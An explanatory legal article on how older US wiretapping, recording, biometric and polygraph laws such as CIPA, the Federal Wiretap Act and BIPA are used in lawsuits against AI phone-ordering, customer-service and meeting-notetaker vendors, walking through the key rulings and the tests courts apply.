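# Old privacy and surveillance laws used in lawsuits against AI systems

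## Which old laws are being used against AI, and why these ones?

In the United States, people who object to how an AI system records, analyses or learns from them often sue under privacy and surveillance laws passed before such systems existed. Eliza Taylor, for example, phoned a Domino's in California to order a pizza. She alleged that the automated voice that took her name, address and card number came from an outside supplier, ConverseNow Technologies, which also used such calls to improve its own product. She sued ConverseNow under a 1967 wiretapping law, and in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025) the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case.

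Other plaintiffs have brought similar claims over chatbots, meeting notetakers, face-recognition databases and software that scores job interviews. They rely on a small number of laws. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) and the Federal Wiretap Act ban wiretapping and secret recording. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers fingerprints, faces and voices. The federal Video Privacy Protection Act (VPPA) protects records of what people watch, and the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act and an older Massachusetts statute ban lie detector tests at work. *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026), by lawyers at ZwillGen, a firm that defends companies, lists many other old laws used against AI, including copyright, employment discrimination and credit reporting laws. Privacy and surveillance laws differ from those because they govern who may listen to, record or measure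 people, or disclose information about them.

Plaintiffs' firms were bringing wiretapping claims over website technology before they turned to AI. Saladrigas and Farley (2025), in *Up Next in Privacy Litigation*, trace the practice to 2020, when firms began suing over session replay, software that tracks a visitor's clicks and mouse movements. Claims over website chatbots followed, then several hundred class actions over pixels, pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to an outside company. By the summer of 2025, plaintiffs were suing the developers of generative AI tools that transcribe and summarise customer service calls. Saladrigas and Farley, who defend companies, describe lawyers who pick a technology first and then search for a statute to fit it. That may well be how the firms work, but it does not determine whether a given claim has merit. In *SB 690* (2026), an analysis of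 a bill to narrow CIPA, staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that many suits over website trackers concerned routine website operations, while the wiretapping and recording cases often involved "highly offensive intrusions".

### What each law was for

By 1928, at least forty-one of the forty-eight states had either banned wiretapping or forbidden telephone and telegraph staff to disclose messages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012). Better equipment led to a second round of laws in the 1960s. California's legislature passed the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967 out of concern about "new devices and techniques for the purpose of eavesdropping upon private communications". Section 631 of the state's Penal Code bans tapping a telephone line with "any machine, instrument, or contrivance, or in any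 other manner", and bans reading a message in transit without the consent of all parties. Section 632 bans recording a "confidential communication" unless everyone in it agrees, a requirement lawyers call all-party consent. In 2015 the legislature added section 638.51 on pen registers, which are devices or processes that record the addressing details of a communication, such as the numbers dialled, but not its contents.

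Congress passed the Federal Wiretap Act in 1968 in response to two Supreme Court decisions on police eavesdropping from the year before. In *Katz v. United States*, the Court held that constitutional limits on police searches covered a listening device on the outside of a public telephone booth. In *Berger v. New York*, it struck down a state's procedure for authorising police eavesdropping. The Act banned wiretapping in general but let police do it under strict court orders. For private recordings, Congress chose one-party consent, which lets a participant record a conversation or allow someone else to record it. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) makes an exception for recordings made "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act" (a tort is a civil wrong, such as invasion of privacy). Plaintiffs use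 this exception to challenge recordings that a business agreed to but its customer did not.

The 1968 Act protected speech, whether over a wire or face to face. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended that protection to electronic communications, which the U.S. Code defines to include transfers of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature". It also widened the meaning of "intercept" from listening alone to the "aural or other acquisition" of a message's contents. Without those changes, nobody could bring a federal wiretapping claim over software that reads typed chat.

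Two narrower federal laws date from 1988. Congress passed the VPPA after a Washington newspaper printed a list of videos rented by Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The law binds businesses that rent, sell or deliver video cassettes "or similar audio visual materials", and most modern disputes about it depend on the meaning of that phrase. Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act after years of doubt about whether polygraphs could screen job applicants, including a sceptical review in 1983 by its own Office of Technology Assessment. The act's definition of a lie detector covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and "any other similar device" whose results someone uses to give an opinion on a person's honesty. Massachusetts had restricted such tests since 1959. Its statute, section 19B of chapter 149 of the General Laws, is broader, covering any "device, mechanism, instrument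 or written examination" that purports to help detect deception.

Illinois wrote its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) with fingerprint payments in mind. The act begins with findings that national companies were testing finger-scan payment at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias in Chicago. The Illinois General Assembly's original bill named one such service, Pay By Touch, whose bankruptcy had raised fears that its customers' fingerprint records would be sold. Legislators reasoned that a person can change a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint. The act therefore requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". A voiceprint is a measured pattern of a voice that can identify the speaker, and its inclusion lets plaintiffs bring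 BIPA claims over voice software. In March 2024 a plaintiff sued Domino's and ConverseNow under BIPA over AI-assisted telephone ordering at 57 or more Illinois restaurants, as ClassAction.org reported in *Domino’s Illegally Captures Illinois Customers’ Voiceprints During Calls, Class Action Says*. The same product also faces a wiretapping claim in another state.

All six laws contain a private right of action, which lets injured people, not only the state, sue. Five of them also provide for statutory damages, an amount set by the law that a plaintiff can claim without proving financial loss.

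| Law | Year | Conduct banned | Consent that makes it lawful | Who may sue | Statutory damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIPA | 1967; pen registers added 2015 | Tapping lines, reading messages in transit, recording confidential conversations, using pen registers | All parties, for tapping and recording; a court order, with some exceptions, for pen registers | Anyone injured by a violation; a 2026 amendment removes this right for pen register claims over websites and apps | $5,000 per violation, or three times actual damages if greater |
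| Federal Wiretap Act | 1968; extended 1986 | Intercepting wire, oral or electronic communications, or disclosing or using the results | One party, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Anyone whose communication the defendant intercepted, disclosed or used | $100 per day of violation or $10,000, whichever is greater |
| VPPA | 1988 | Knowingly disclosing what an identifiable customer rented, bought or watched | The customer's informed written consent, separate from other terms | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | At least $2,500 |
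| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | 1988 | Private employers requiring or requesting lie detector tests, with narrow exemptions | None; workers cannot waive the ban | Employees and job applicants | None; courts can order a job, reinstatement or lost pay |
| Massachusetts lie detector statute | 1959; later amended | Employers requesting or giving lie detector tests | None | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | At least $500 per violation |
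| BIPA | 2008 | Collecting biometric data without notice and release; selling it; disclosing it without consent | Written release after written notice | Anyone aggrieved by a violation | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if greater |

The federal wiretapping law originally set lower damages of $100 a day or $1,000, according to the 1968 text preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code. OpenJurist's *Recovery of civil damages authorized* records that appeals courts now disagree about whether a judge must award the modern sum. The federal polygraph law sets no fixed sum, which makes the Massachusetts statute more attractive to plaintiffs who never lost a job or wages.

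### Why plaintiffs choose them

Privacy injuries are hard to price. A customer who learns that an unseen company recorded a pizza order has usually lost no money, so a claim for actual losses would be worth little. Section 637.2 of the California Penal Code lets plaintiffs claim $5,000 per violation even if they neither suffered nor were threatened with actual damages. Lawyers can then bring a class action, one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same claim, and seek that sum for each member of the class.

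Sums that large attract lawsuits. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which sponsored the California bill on behalf of businesses, counted about 600 CIPA lawsuits against businesses in the state in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. The committee's staff attributed the surge mainly to advertising trackers on websites, so the count is a poor measure of litigation over AI. But the increase suggests that lawyers quickly reuse a legal theory once defendants start paying to settle.

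The wording of the laws also helps plaintiffs. Drafters often described a result, such as learning the contents of a message, without specifying the equipment. In *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), a federal court in California considered whether tracking software inside phone apps could be a pen register. It pointed to the statutory phrase "a device or process" and held that judges should look less at the form of the tool than at what it collects. The California Supreme Court has also told judges to read CIPA in the way that gives greater protection to privacy. Companies object that such readings stretch a law beyond what legislators had in mind. The committee's staff largely agreed about pen registers, finding that legislators in 2015 had given little, if any, thought to online activity. The objection is weaker for wiretapping, because the 1967 legislature was reacting to new technology and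 wrote section 631 to cover tapping by any machine "or in any other manner".

Plaintiffs also have few alternatives. Congress has passed no general privacy law that individuals can enforce. It has legislated subject by subject, so federal law protects records of a person's video rentals more closely than records of most of their shopping. California has a general law, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets people find out what data a business has collected about them, have it deleted and opt out of its sale. But it covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, and individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. For other violations, they depend on the state's Attorney General and its privacy agency to act.

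The central dispute over the California bill was whether that law should displace CIPA online. Business groups argued that legislators had deliberately chosen an opt-out system because people who are constantly asked for consent just click "I agree". Privacy groups answered that an opt-out is of little use against a company the consumer does not know is there. The privacy groups have the stronger argument in the case of a supplier that answers a restaurant's telephone in the restaurant's name, because a caller can hardly opt out of a company she has never heard of. Legislators left CIPA's wiretapping and recording sections alone. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that the amendment ends only private suits over online pen registers, and that the Attorney General can still enforce the ban on them.

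### How far a lawsuit gets, and what each stage decides

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what happened and alleges which laws the defendant broke. The complaint proves only that the plaintiff has made these accusations. If the plaintiff wants to represent a class, the class is only proposed until a judge approves it.

The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss, an early request to end the case. The judge decides it as if the facts alleged in the complaint were true, and the plaintiff has to show what the Supreme Court has called "more than a sheer possibility" that the defendant acted unlawfully. A judge who refuses to dismiss has decided that the statute could cover the alleged conduct, but has not decided whether the defendant did it. The order in Taylor's case therefore did not find that ConverseNow wiretapped anyone. In federal court the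 plaintiff also needs standing, meaning a concrete injury, and the defendant can contest standing at any point.

Dismissals are also often provisional, because judges commonly let plaintiffs rewrite their complaints. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a suit over customer chat software, the judge found in 2023 that the complaint did not show that Salesforce could use the chats for its own purposes. An amended complaint detailing how the company trained AI models on the chats succeeded in 2024. These orders do not bind other trial judges, who have read the same section of CIPA in opposite ways. Only an appeals court can settle the reading for the courts below it, and few of these cases have reached one. In July 2026 the committee's staff found no published decision by a California appeals court on whether the pen register section covers software.

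If the case survives, both sides must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This may be the first time anyone outside the company learns what it did with the recordings. The judge can then decide the case on that evidence if the important facts are not in dispute, or send it to trial.

Class certification is a separate decision about whether one person may sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Among other things, the judge considers whether the questions class members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. Consent can be an obstacle, because if some callers heard a warning about recording and others did not, their claims may not belong together. Certification does not mean the defendant broke the law, but it greatly increases what the defendant would have to pay if it lost, and many defendants settle soon afterwards.

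A judge must approve a class action settlement, but reviews whether the terms are fair to the class without deciding who was right. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from online photographs, settled BIPA claims for a 23% stake in the company, worth about $51.75 million. The size of the settlement reflects what Clearview stood to lose, but it gives other courts no ruling to follow. Some smaller disputes never reach a judge because the business pays in response to a demand letter.

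Most rulings on AI under these laws so far have been on motions to dismiss, with some favoring plaintiffs and others defendants. WilmerHale's *Year in Review*, a survey of 2025 by a firm that defends companies, contrasts Taylor's success with *Rodriguez v. ByteDance*, in which a federal judge in Illinois dismissed wiretapping claims against a technology company over its alleged use of personal data to train AI. The judge found the allegations too speculative without concrete facts about interception or disclosure, so a later plaintiff who has those facts might still get past a motion to dismiss.

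## When is an AI system on a phone call a wiretapper?

A business that puts an AI system on its telephone line usually rents the system from another company. Lawyers call the business the deployer and the other company the vendor. Some of these systems answer the call themselves, as ConverseNow's did for Domino's. Others stay silent while a human employee talks, transcribe the conversation and suggest replies. In both cases, the vendor receives the caller's words, although she never dialled it. Most of the litigation over AI on the telephone is about whether the vendor is an eavesdropper or merely part of the deployer's equipment.

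### What section 631 forbids

Section 631 of CIPA bans wiretapping, reading messages in transit, using what was learned in either way, and helping or employing someone else to do any of these things. The ban on taps covers unauthorised connections to any telephone "wire, line, cable, or instrument", and the ban on reading covers attempts to learn "the contents or meaning" of a communication. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in Taylor's case that a defendant can be liable for breaking any one of these bans, but a claim over use requires proof of a tap or an unauthorised reading. Deployers mainly risk liability under the ban on helping. In *Tate v. VITAS Healthcare*, a caller claimed that Invoca, a company that analyses phone calls for businesses, had wiretapped her, and that the healthcare provider she had phoned was liable for aiding Invoca.

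The contents of a call are what the people on it say, as opposed to facts such as the number dialled or how long they talked. A transcript plainly includes the contents. The statute's words "or meaning" also matter for AI, because software can label a call by the caller's mood or purpose without keeping a word-for-word record. Under that wording, such labelling looks like learning what the caller meant.

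Whether a call is intercepted "in transit" depends on timing. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has defined interception of a telephone call under federal law as "acquisition contemporaneous with transmission", and judges sometimes look to the federal cases when they read section 631. On that reading, software that transcribes a call as the caller speaks intercepts it, but someone who studies a recording a week later does not. ConverseNow argued that it was a party to the conversation because Domino's had routed the call to ConverseNow's servers. Judge Susan Illston disagreed because, according to the complaint, Taylor had dialled Domino's, heard "Thank you for calling Domino's" and believed that she was talking to Domino's.

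The vendor must also have acted deliberately. Judge Illston applied the federal standard, which excludes only "accident or mistake", and held that it was enough to allege that ConverseNow had "custom-tailored" its technology to the phone system at Domino's. A vendor whose product exists to process calls will rarely win on this point. Some judges refuse to apply section 631 to internet traffic, but that objection is much weaker for telephone calls, which legislators clearly meant the law to cover.

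### Recording a call: sections 632 and 632.7

Section 632 covers eavesdropping on or recording a "confidential communication" with an electronic device. The term includes any conversation in circumstances suggesting that one of the parties wants it kept between them, unless the parties could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a conversation is confidential if a party has "an objectively reasonable expectation that the conversation is not being overheard or recorded".

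Under that definition, the subject of a call should not matter much, since people can talk about trivial things and still assume that nobody is recording them, but judges consider it anyway. ConverseNow told the court that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston called the argument flippant and held that it was enough at this stage that Taylor had shared his name, address and card number. She distinguished *Swarts v. Home Depot*, in which the customer had used an online chat to ask about exchanges and pending orders and did not claim to have given any financial information.

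Section 632 requires the consent of all parties, so it binds the business using the AI system as well as the vendor. A restaurant that secretly recorded customers' calls on its own machine could breach it with no outside company involved.

Section 632.7 bans recording calls that involve a cellular or cordless telephone unless everyone consents, even if the call is not confidential. These telephones send speech by radio. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) explains that the legislature wrote the section to stop people from intercepting and recording these calls. A confidentiality requirement could have defeated that purpose, because callers who knew that strangers could listen with a radio receiver could hardly claim a reasonable expectation that nobody was listening. The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that the section applies to parties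 to a call as well as outsiders.

A recent ruling may keep many AI calls out of section 632.7. On 23 June 2026, in *Guerra v. Papa John's International*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler granted summary judgment, a decision on the evidence without a trial, to the pizza chain and to Cognizant, its call centre operator. Daily Journal's *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones* (2026) reports that she concluded the section does not require consent when one end of the call uses VoIP, a system that carries calls over the internet. Loeb & Loeb, a firm that defends companies, overstates the authority of one magistrate judge in regarding the ruling as a fundamental shift. But if other judges followed her, many claims would fail, because business phone systems, including those with AI features, often run over the internet.

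### A tape recorder or a second listener

Under section 631, a party to a conversation cannot be liable for wiretapping it. This rule, the party exception, draws heavily on *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), in which a man recorded his own telephone conversation and later played the recording to other people. A California appeals court ruled in his favour because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation". In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), the California Supreme Court found a valid claim against a person who had listened in on a call between the plaintiff and his ex-wife at her request. The court distinguished someone who repeats a conversation afterwards from an "unannounced second auditor, whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

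An AI vendor resembles the tape recorder because its software does a job for one of the parties, but it also resembles the friend on the line because it is separate from the parties and its system takes in everything the caller says in real time.

Judges first had to choose between the two comparisons when they heard lawsuits over websites. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the weight-loss company Noom had recorded visitors to its website with session replay software from FullStory. The judge held that FullStory was an extension of Noom and not a third party, because it captured and stored data for Noom and let Noom analyse them, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that FullStory used the data itself. Under what lawyers now call the extension test, a vendor is an eavesdropper only if it uses the data for its own purposes.

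The rival test, known as the capability test, comes from *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a case over similar software supplied by ActiveProspect. The first judge dismissed the suit twice, reasoning that Javier had accepted a privacy policy by clicking "View my Quote". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* recounts that the Ninth Circuit reversed because a click could not give consent to collection that had already happened. When the case returned in 2023, a different judge held that ActiveProspect was a third party if it was capable of using the recordings for another purpose, whether or not it did so.

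The best argument for the capability test is that section 631 punishes using a message's contents separately from learning them. If a vendor became a third party only by using what it learned, nobody could break the ban on learning a message's contents without also breaking the ban on use, and the separate ban on use would be redundant. *Ribas* also supports the test. The California Supreme Court was concerned with the presence of an unannounced listener and did not ask what the ex-wife's friend meant to do with the conversation.

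A business may use its own recorder on its own calls without breaching section 631. Defenders of the extension test can argue that renting the recorder should not turn the same recording into a wiretap, since few businesses build their own software and a supplier that only stores recordings and hands them back adds no new listener. They can also object that the capability test bases liability, under a statute with criminal penalties, on something the supplier may never do. Any company that keeps data on its own servers could in principle use them for another purpose.

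The textual argument for the capability test is strong, but it supports a broader rule than the test's supporters want. Section 631 does not mention capability, and its ban on learning contents does not mention use by a third party. If use is irrelevant, the natural conclusion is that every separate company is a third party. Some judges have reached that conclusion, as in *Saleh v. Nike* (2021), though Illston found the approach "less helpful". The capability test is better understood as a compromise that separates machines like the one in *Rogers*, which can do nothing with what they record, from listeners who can use what they hear. With AI, the compromise favours plaintiffs because a company that holds transcripts can usually train a model on them.

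The choice of test makes no difference for many complaints. In several suits over online chat software at retailers such as Hot Topic and American Eagle, the plaintiffs did not allege that the supplier used the chats for anything except its client's benefit. In *Cody v. Ring* (2024), the court found the allegation that a supplier harvested transcripts too "generalized and vague" even under the capability test. A plaintiff who can quote a supplier's statement that it trains on customers' conversations can usually satisfy either test.

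### The California rulings on AI vendors

*Ambriz v. Google* shows the capability test deciding a case. The plaintiffs had phoned customer service lines at Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, according to FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*. These companies used Google Cloud Contact Center AI, which supplies a "virtual agent" to talk to callers. When a human employee takes over, the software keeps transcribing the call and gives the employee suggestions. The Northern District of California dismissed an earlier complaint in June 2024, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). On 10 February 2025 the court let an amended complaint proceed.

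Google had argued that it only provided a tool, like a tape recorder, and took no part in the calls. The law firm Goodwin notes that Google also denied training its models on the data, which it could do only with its business customers' permission. The judge thought this denial was irrelevant because Google's terms of service allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if a client agreed, which made it plausible that Google had the technological capability to do so. The extension test might well have ended the case, because Google maintained that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it trained on the calls.

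The judge also rejected Google's other defences. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) describes Google's argument that the software had done the listening, and that software is not a "person" under section 631. The judge replied that a corporation is legally a person and that Google had acted through its technology. The plaintiffs met the requirement that the communication be in transit by alleging that the software identified a caller's intent and transcribed calls "in real time". Google also pointed out that the complaint did not make clear what kind of telephone the plaintiffs had used. The judge held that a smartphone is a telephone "instrument" and that limiting the law to landlines would defeat the legislature's aim of protecting privacy.

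On 11 August 2025, Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*. Taylor's allegations would probably have satisfied the extension test too, because they described ConverseNow actually using the calls. The company worked in more than a thousand restaurants across 43 states, and its website advertised a "self-learning system" that improved by processing millions of conversations each month. Its privacy policy listed improving its platform, advertisements, products and services among its uses of data. Human agents sometimes listened in to finish complicated orders and to help the system learn from them.

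Illston found *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services*, a 2024 decision from Washington state that applied the same section of CIPA, a closer match than the website cases. A customer had discussed his banking by phone with Capital One, which used Amazon's call software, and Amazon's terms reserved a right to use call content to develop its AI. The judge in that case saw "no evidence" that the software was incapable of other uses. That phrasing is generous to plaintiffs because it comes close to requiring the vendor to show that it could not use the data, even though a plaintiff normally has to allege the facts that make a defendant liable. Illston added that while being able to use the data can make a vendor a third party, a claim under the separate ban on use still requires actual use.

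The vendor in *Valencia v. Invoca* supplied software that records calls to a client's support line and returns dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts. The suit concerns calls by AT&T customers and is before Judge Hernan Vera in the Central District of California, according to Law360's *Martin Valencia et al v. Invoca, Inc* (2025). Vera refused to dismiss it on 17 November 2025. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, say that he adopted the "mere capability" approach and found it sufficient that the plaintiffs alleged Invoca could use the data for its own purposes and did so. The features at issue included phrase-spotting and sentiment detection. *Valencia* adds another judge to those who accept the capability approach, but it doesn't test a case like Google's, because the plaintiffs alleged use as well as capability.

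Plaintiffs now write their complaints with these rulings in mind. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court, a woman says that she called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent supplied by SoundHound. She alleges that it transcribed the call in real time, collected her name and card number, and kept the information to improve its AI models. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that she cites SoundHound's own privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversational data to improve its services and shares some information with partners, as evidence that SoundHound listens for its own purposes as well as Chipotle's. A vendor therefore runs a risk by disclosing its practices in a document that callers never see, because plaintiffs' lawyers can cite the disclosure but it does not give the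 vendor the callers' consent.

Thompson sued under sections 631, 632 and 632.7 and under state privacy and unfair competition law, but not under the Federal Wiretap Act. Bleicher and Landis, who defend companies, think she probably left out the federal claim to stay in state court, where standing can be easier to show. That may not work, since Tate also began her case in state court and it ended up in federal court.

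### Standing and the missing appeal

Thompson had good reason to avoid federal court. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit decided *Popa v. Microsoft*, a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law over session replay software called Clarity. The court held that Popa lacked standing because she had identified no "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information" that the software collected. It compared the software to a shop clerk who watches customers. Aiello (2025) argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that the ruling could end the capability test in federal court, because the ability to misuse data is not a concrete injury.

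Her argument treats two separate issues as one. The vendor's capability helps a judge decide whether it was an outsider, while the injury, if there is one, is that the outsider listened. A caller who gave her card number while a company she didn't know about was listening has a stronger claim to injury than someone whose mouse movements a website recorded. *Popa* is a more serious threat to suits over calls in which the customer disclosed nothing sensitive, and those callers may make up most of a proposed class.

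Aiello also expected Google to appeal in *Ambriz*. A company usually cannot appeal an order refusing to dismiss until the case is over, however, and many defendants settle before then. This helps to explain why trial judges have been left to disagree for so long. The Ninth Circuit touched on the party exception three times in 2025 without choosing between the tests:

- In June it held that Papa John's could not eavesdrop on its own conversation with a visitor to its website, as Bloomberg Law's *Papa John’s Takes Ninth Circuit Win in ‘Session Replay’ Lawsuit* (2025) reported.
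- In July it upheld a win for the shoe company Converse over an outside supplier's website chat tool. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*, written for businesses, says that the decision made it "significantly harder" for plaintiffs to use CIPA against such tools.
- In October it upheld the dismissal of a suit over a browser extension that allegedly intercepted users' communications with search engines. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs had failed to allege that the extension's owner was not a party to those communications.

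The October case is closest to the AI cases because the defendant was a software maker. But it had supplied its extension to the people who later sued, whereas ConverseNow had supplied its software to the other party to the call. A state case such as Thompson's could settle the question sooner, since California's appeals courts have final authority on the meaning of the state's statutes and federal judges would follow them.

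### The federal exception for communication services

A very similar complaint failed under federal law. Megan Lisota phoned an Illinois dental practice, Tru Family Dental, several times to make appointments. Heartland Dental ran the practice's administration and had moved its phones to RingCentral, an internet telephone provider whose AI transcribes calls, summarises them and assesses the caller's tone. Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral only under the Federal Wiretap Act. On 13 January 2026, in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC*, Judge Lindsay Jenkins, who sits on the federal trial court for northern Illinois, held that Lisota had standing, because secret listening resembles the traditional civil wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs, but dismissed the claim.

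Under the Act, to "intercept" a call is to acquire its contents with a device, but equipment that a provider of communication services uses "in the ordinary course of its business" does not count as a device. If RingCentral's software falls within that exception, there was no interception, and Heartland cannot be liable for arranging one.

Judges read the exception in two ways. The narrow reading requires some link between the interception and the provider's ability to deliver its service. Judges have used this reading against Google and Facebook, which allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising. Under the broad reading, the exception covers anything a provider does for a legitimate business purpose. Lisota argued for the narrow reading and said that AI analysis is unnecessary for making and receiving calls. Jenkins held that she lost even on that reading. Her own complaint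 quoted RingCentral's advertising for an "AI-powered business communications platform" with live transcripts, summaries and analysis of a caller's emotional state, which RingCentral could not deliver without listening.

Lisota's better point was that RingCentral also used the calls to refine its algorithms for other products and other customers. Jenkins treated this as at least "incidental" to the service, because the company's terms described using data to improve and maintain it. She contrasted advertising, which only brings in money to pay for a service, with training, which improves the service directly. The distinction is sensible for a transcription tool that learns from the calls it transcribes, but much less convincing when the calls are used to train other products, a point Lisota had raised in her written argument. Jenkins's reasoning would also let a provider widen the exception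 by selling more call analysis as part of its phone service, since more listening would then count as ordinary.

Lisota filed a new complaint on 3 February, the National Law Review reported, and Jenkins dismissed it too, on 24 July 2026. In response to the objection that the defendants' reading had no limit, the judge wrote that the facts fell "well within the one that plainly exists", according to Busch's *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*, from Becker's Dental, adds that Lisota cannot amend again because she had already had the chance.

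Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to respond by filing where they can also use a state law such as CIPA. Lisota did not dispute that RingCentral provides a communication service, but a company such as ConverseNow, which sells restaurants software for taking orders, would have to establish that it provides one before it could use the exception.

### One call, with the facts changed

Suppose a customer in California phones a restaurant from her mobile. A vendor's AI voice answers in the restaurant's name, takes her name, address and card number, and records the call. Nobody mentions the vendor or the recording. The table uses the rulings above to show whether her claim against the vendor would survive a motion to dismiss as the facts change.

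| Facts | Section 631, extension test | Section 631, capability test | Section 632 | Federal Wiretap Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor only stores the recording for the restaurant | No | Only if she can show that it could do more | Yes | No |
| The vendor trains its AI on the call | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The vendor could train on the call, but its contract forbids it | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
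| The vendor trains on the call, and she first hears "this call may be recorded" | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| The vendor trains on the call, and she first hears its name and what it does with calls | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |

In the opening version, the extension test favours the vendor because it acts like a tape recorder. The result under the capability test is less clear. The judge who dismissed the original complaint in *Yockey v. Salesforce* applied that test, but the *Gladstone* judge looked for proof that the software was incapable of other uses and might have let the same complaint proceed. Once the vendor trains on the calls, both tests go against it.

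The two tests may again give different results if a contract forbids training. Under the extension test, the vendor is again in FullStory's position. Under the capability test, it is less clear whether the contract protects the vendor. Pearl Cohen's *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI According to Federal Court* reads *Ambriz* to mean that a vendor with the technical ability to exploit calls may be liable even if its contracts restrict it. But Google's terms allowed training with a client's permission, so the judge did not have to decide whether an outright ban would protect a vendor. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, recommends both forbidding such use by contract and disabling it in the software. That is sound advice, because a vendor whose system discards each recording after delivery has a much stronger defense under the capability test than one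 that has only promised not to use the recordings.

An announcement that a call may be recorded might not cover every company that records it. Callers to DISH and DirecTV heard that the companies were recording them for quality assurance. In *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that this was not consent for Invoca to record. He also held that the callers could expect to keep the conversation from Invoca, so their section 632 claim survived. Thompson makes the same argument about Chipotle's announcement. That announcement should still help Chipotle itself under section 632, since a customer who hears it can hardly expect that nobody is recording.

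An announcement that names the vendor and explains what the vendor does with calls should defeat the claim under both tests if it plays before recording starts. Wilson Sonsini suggests either making such an announcement or barring the vendor from using calls for product improvement and training, but warns that some courts may require both.

Federal law almost always gives a different answer, because one party's consent is enough and the restaurant has agreed to the vendor's presence. The caller could get around this by showing that the recording had a criminal or tortious purpose. The vendor in this example could also argue that it is a party to the call, an argument that failed in Taylor's case. Jenkins noted that under the federal Act anyone who takes part in a call is a party to it, even if the caller did not intend to reach them. An AI voice that answers the phone and takes the order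 seems to fit that description better than silent software that analyses a conversation between two people.

If the customer had only asked when the restaurant closed, her section 632 claim would be much weaker, because judges have relied on card numbers and similar details to find a call confidential. Section 631 would still apply, since it protects contents of any kind. Section 632.7 would also still apply because she called from a mobile phone, unless the judge followed *Guerra* and the restaurant's line ran over the internet.

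## Can an AI notetaker record people who never agreed to it?

On 24 February 2025, Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting in which another participant was using Otter Notetaker, Otter.ai software that transcribes meetings as people talk. Brewer had no Otter account and had never accepted the company's terms. He alleges that Otter recorded him and used the conversation to train its AI models. The callers in the telephone cases had at least chosen to contact the business that used the AI. In an online meeting, any participant can bring a notetaker, and the others may never have heard of the company that makes it.

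### A visible bot and an invisible one

Brewer described how Otter's software works in his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025). The software joins a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams meeting as a separate participant and sends the conversation to Otter in real time. If the host has no Otter account, the software asks only the host for permission to join and record, and only the host can switch it off. If the host has linked Otter to a meeting account, the software may join without asking anybody. Otter can email participants about the recording beforehand, but Brewer alleges that this setting is off by default.

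Granola, a rival product, captures sound from its user's computer instead of joining the meeting, according to PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models*. The microphone picks up the user's voice, and the computer's audio output supplies everyone else's. Granola can transcribe almost any internet call this way, as well as in-person conversations. It sends the sound to a transcription company, which transcribes it in real time. Users can notify the others through a message in the meeting chat or a mark on their own video, but both are off by default. On its website, Granola promised customers that "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

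A person who sees a notetaker in the list of participants can object, leave or say less. Some lawyers eject the bots before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026). Someone who notices the bot and stays has arguably agreed to the recording. Granola can hardly make that argument, because it doesn't appear in the list. For this reason, *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026), by Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that advises companies, concludes that Granola is in a weaker position than Otter on notice.

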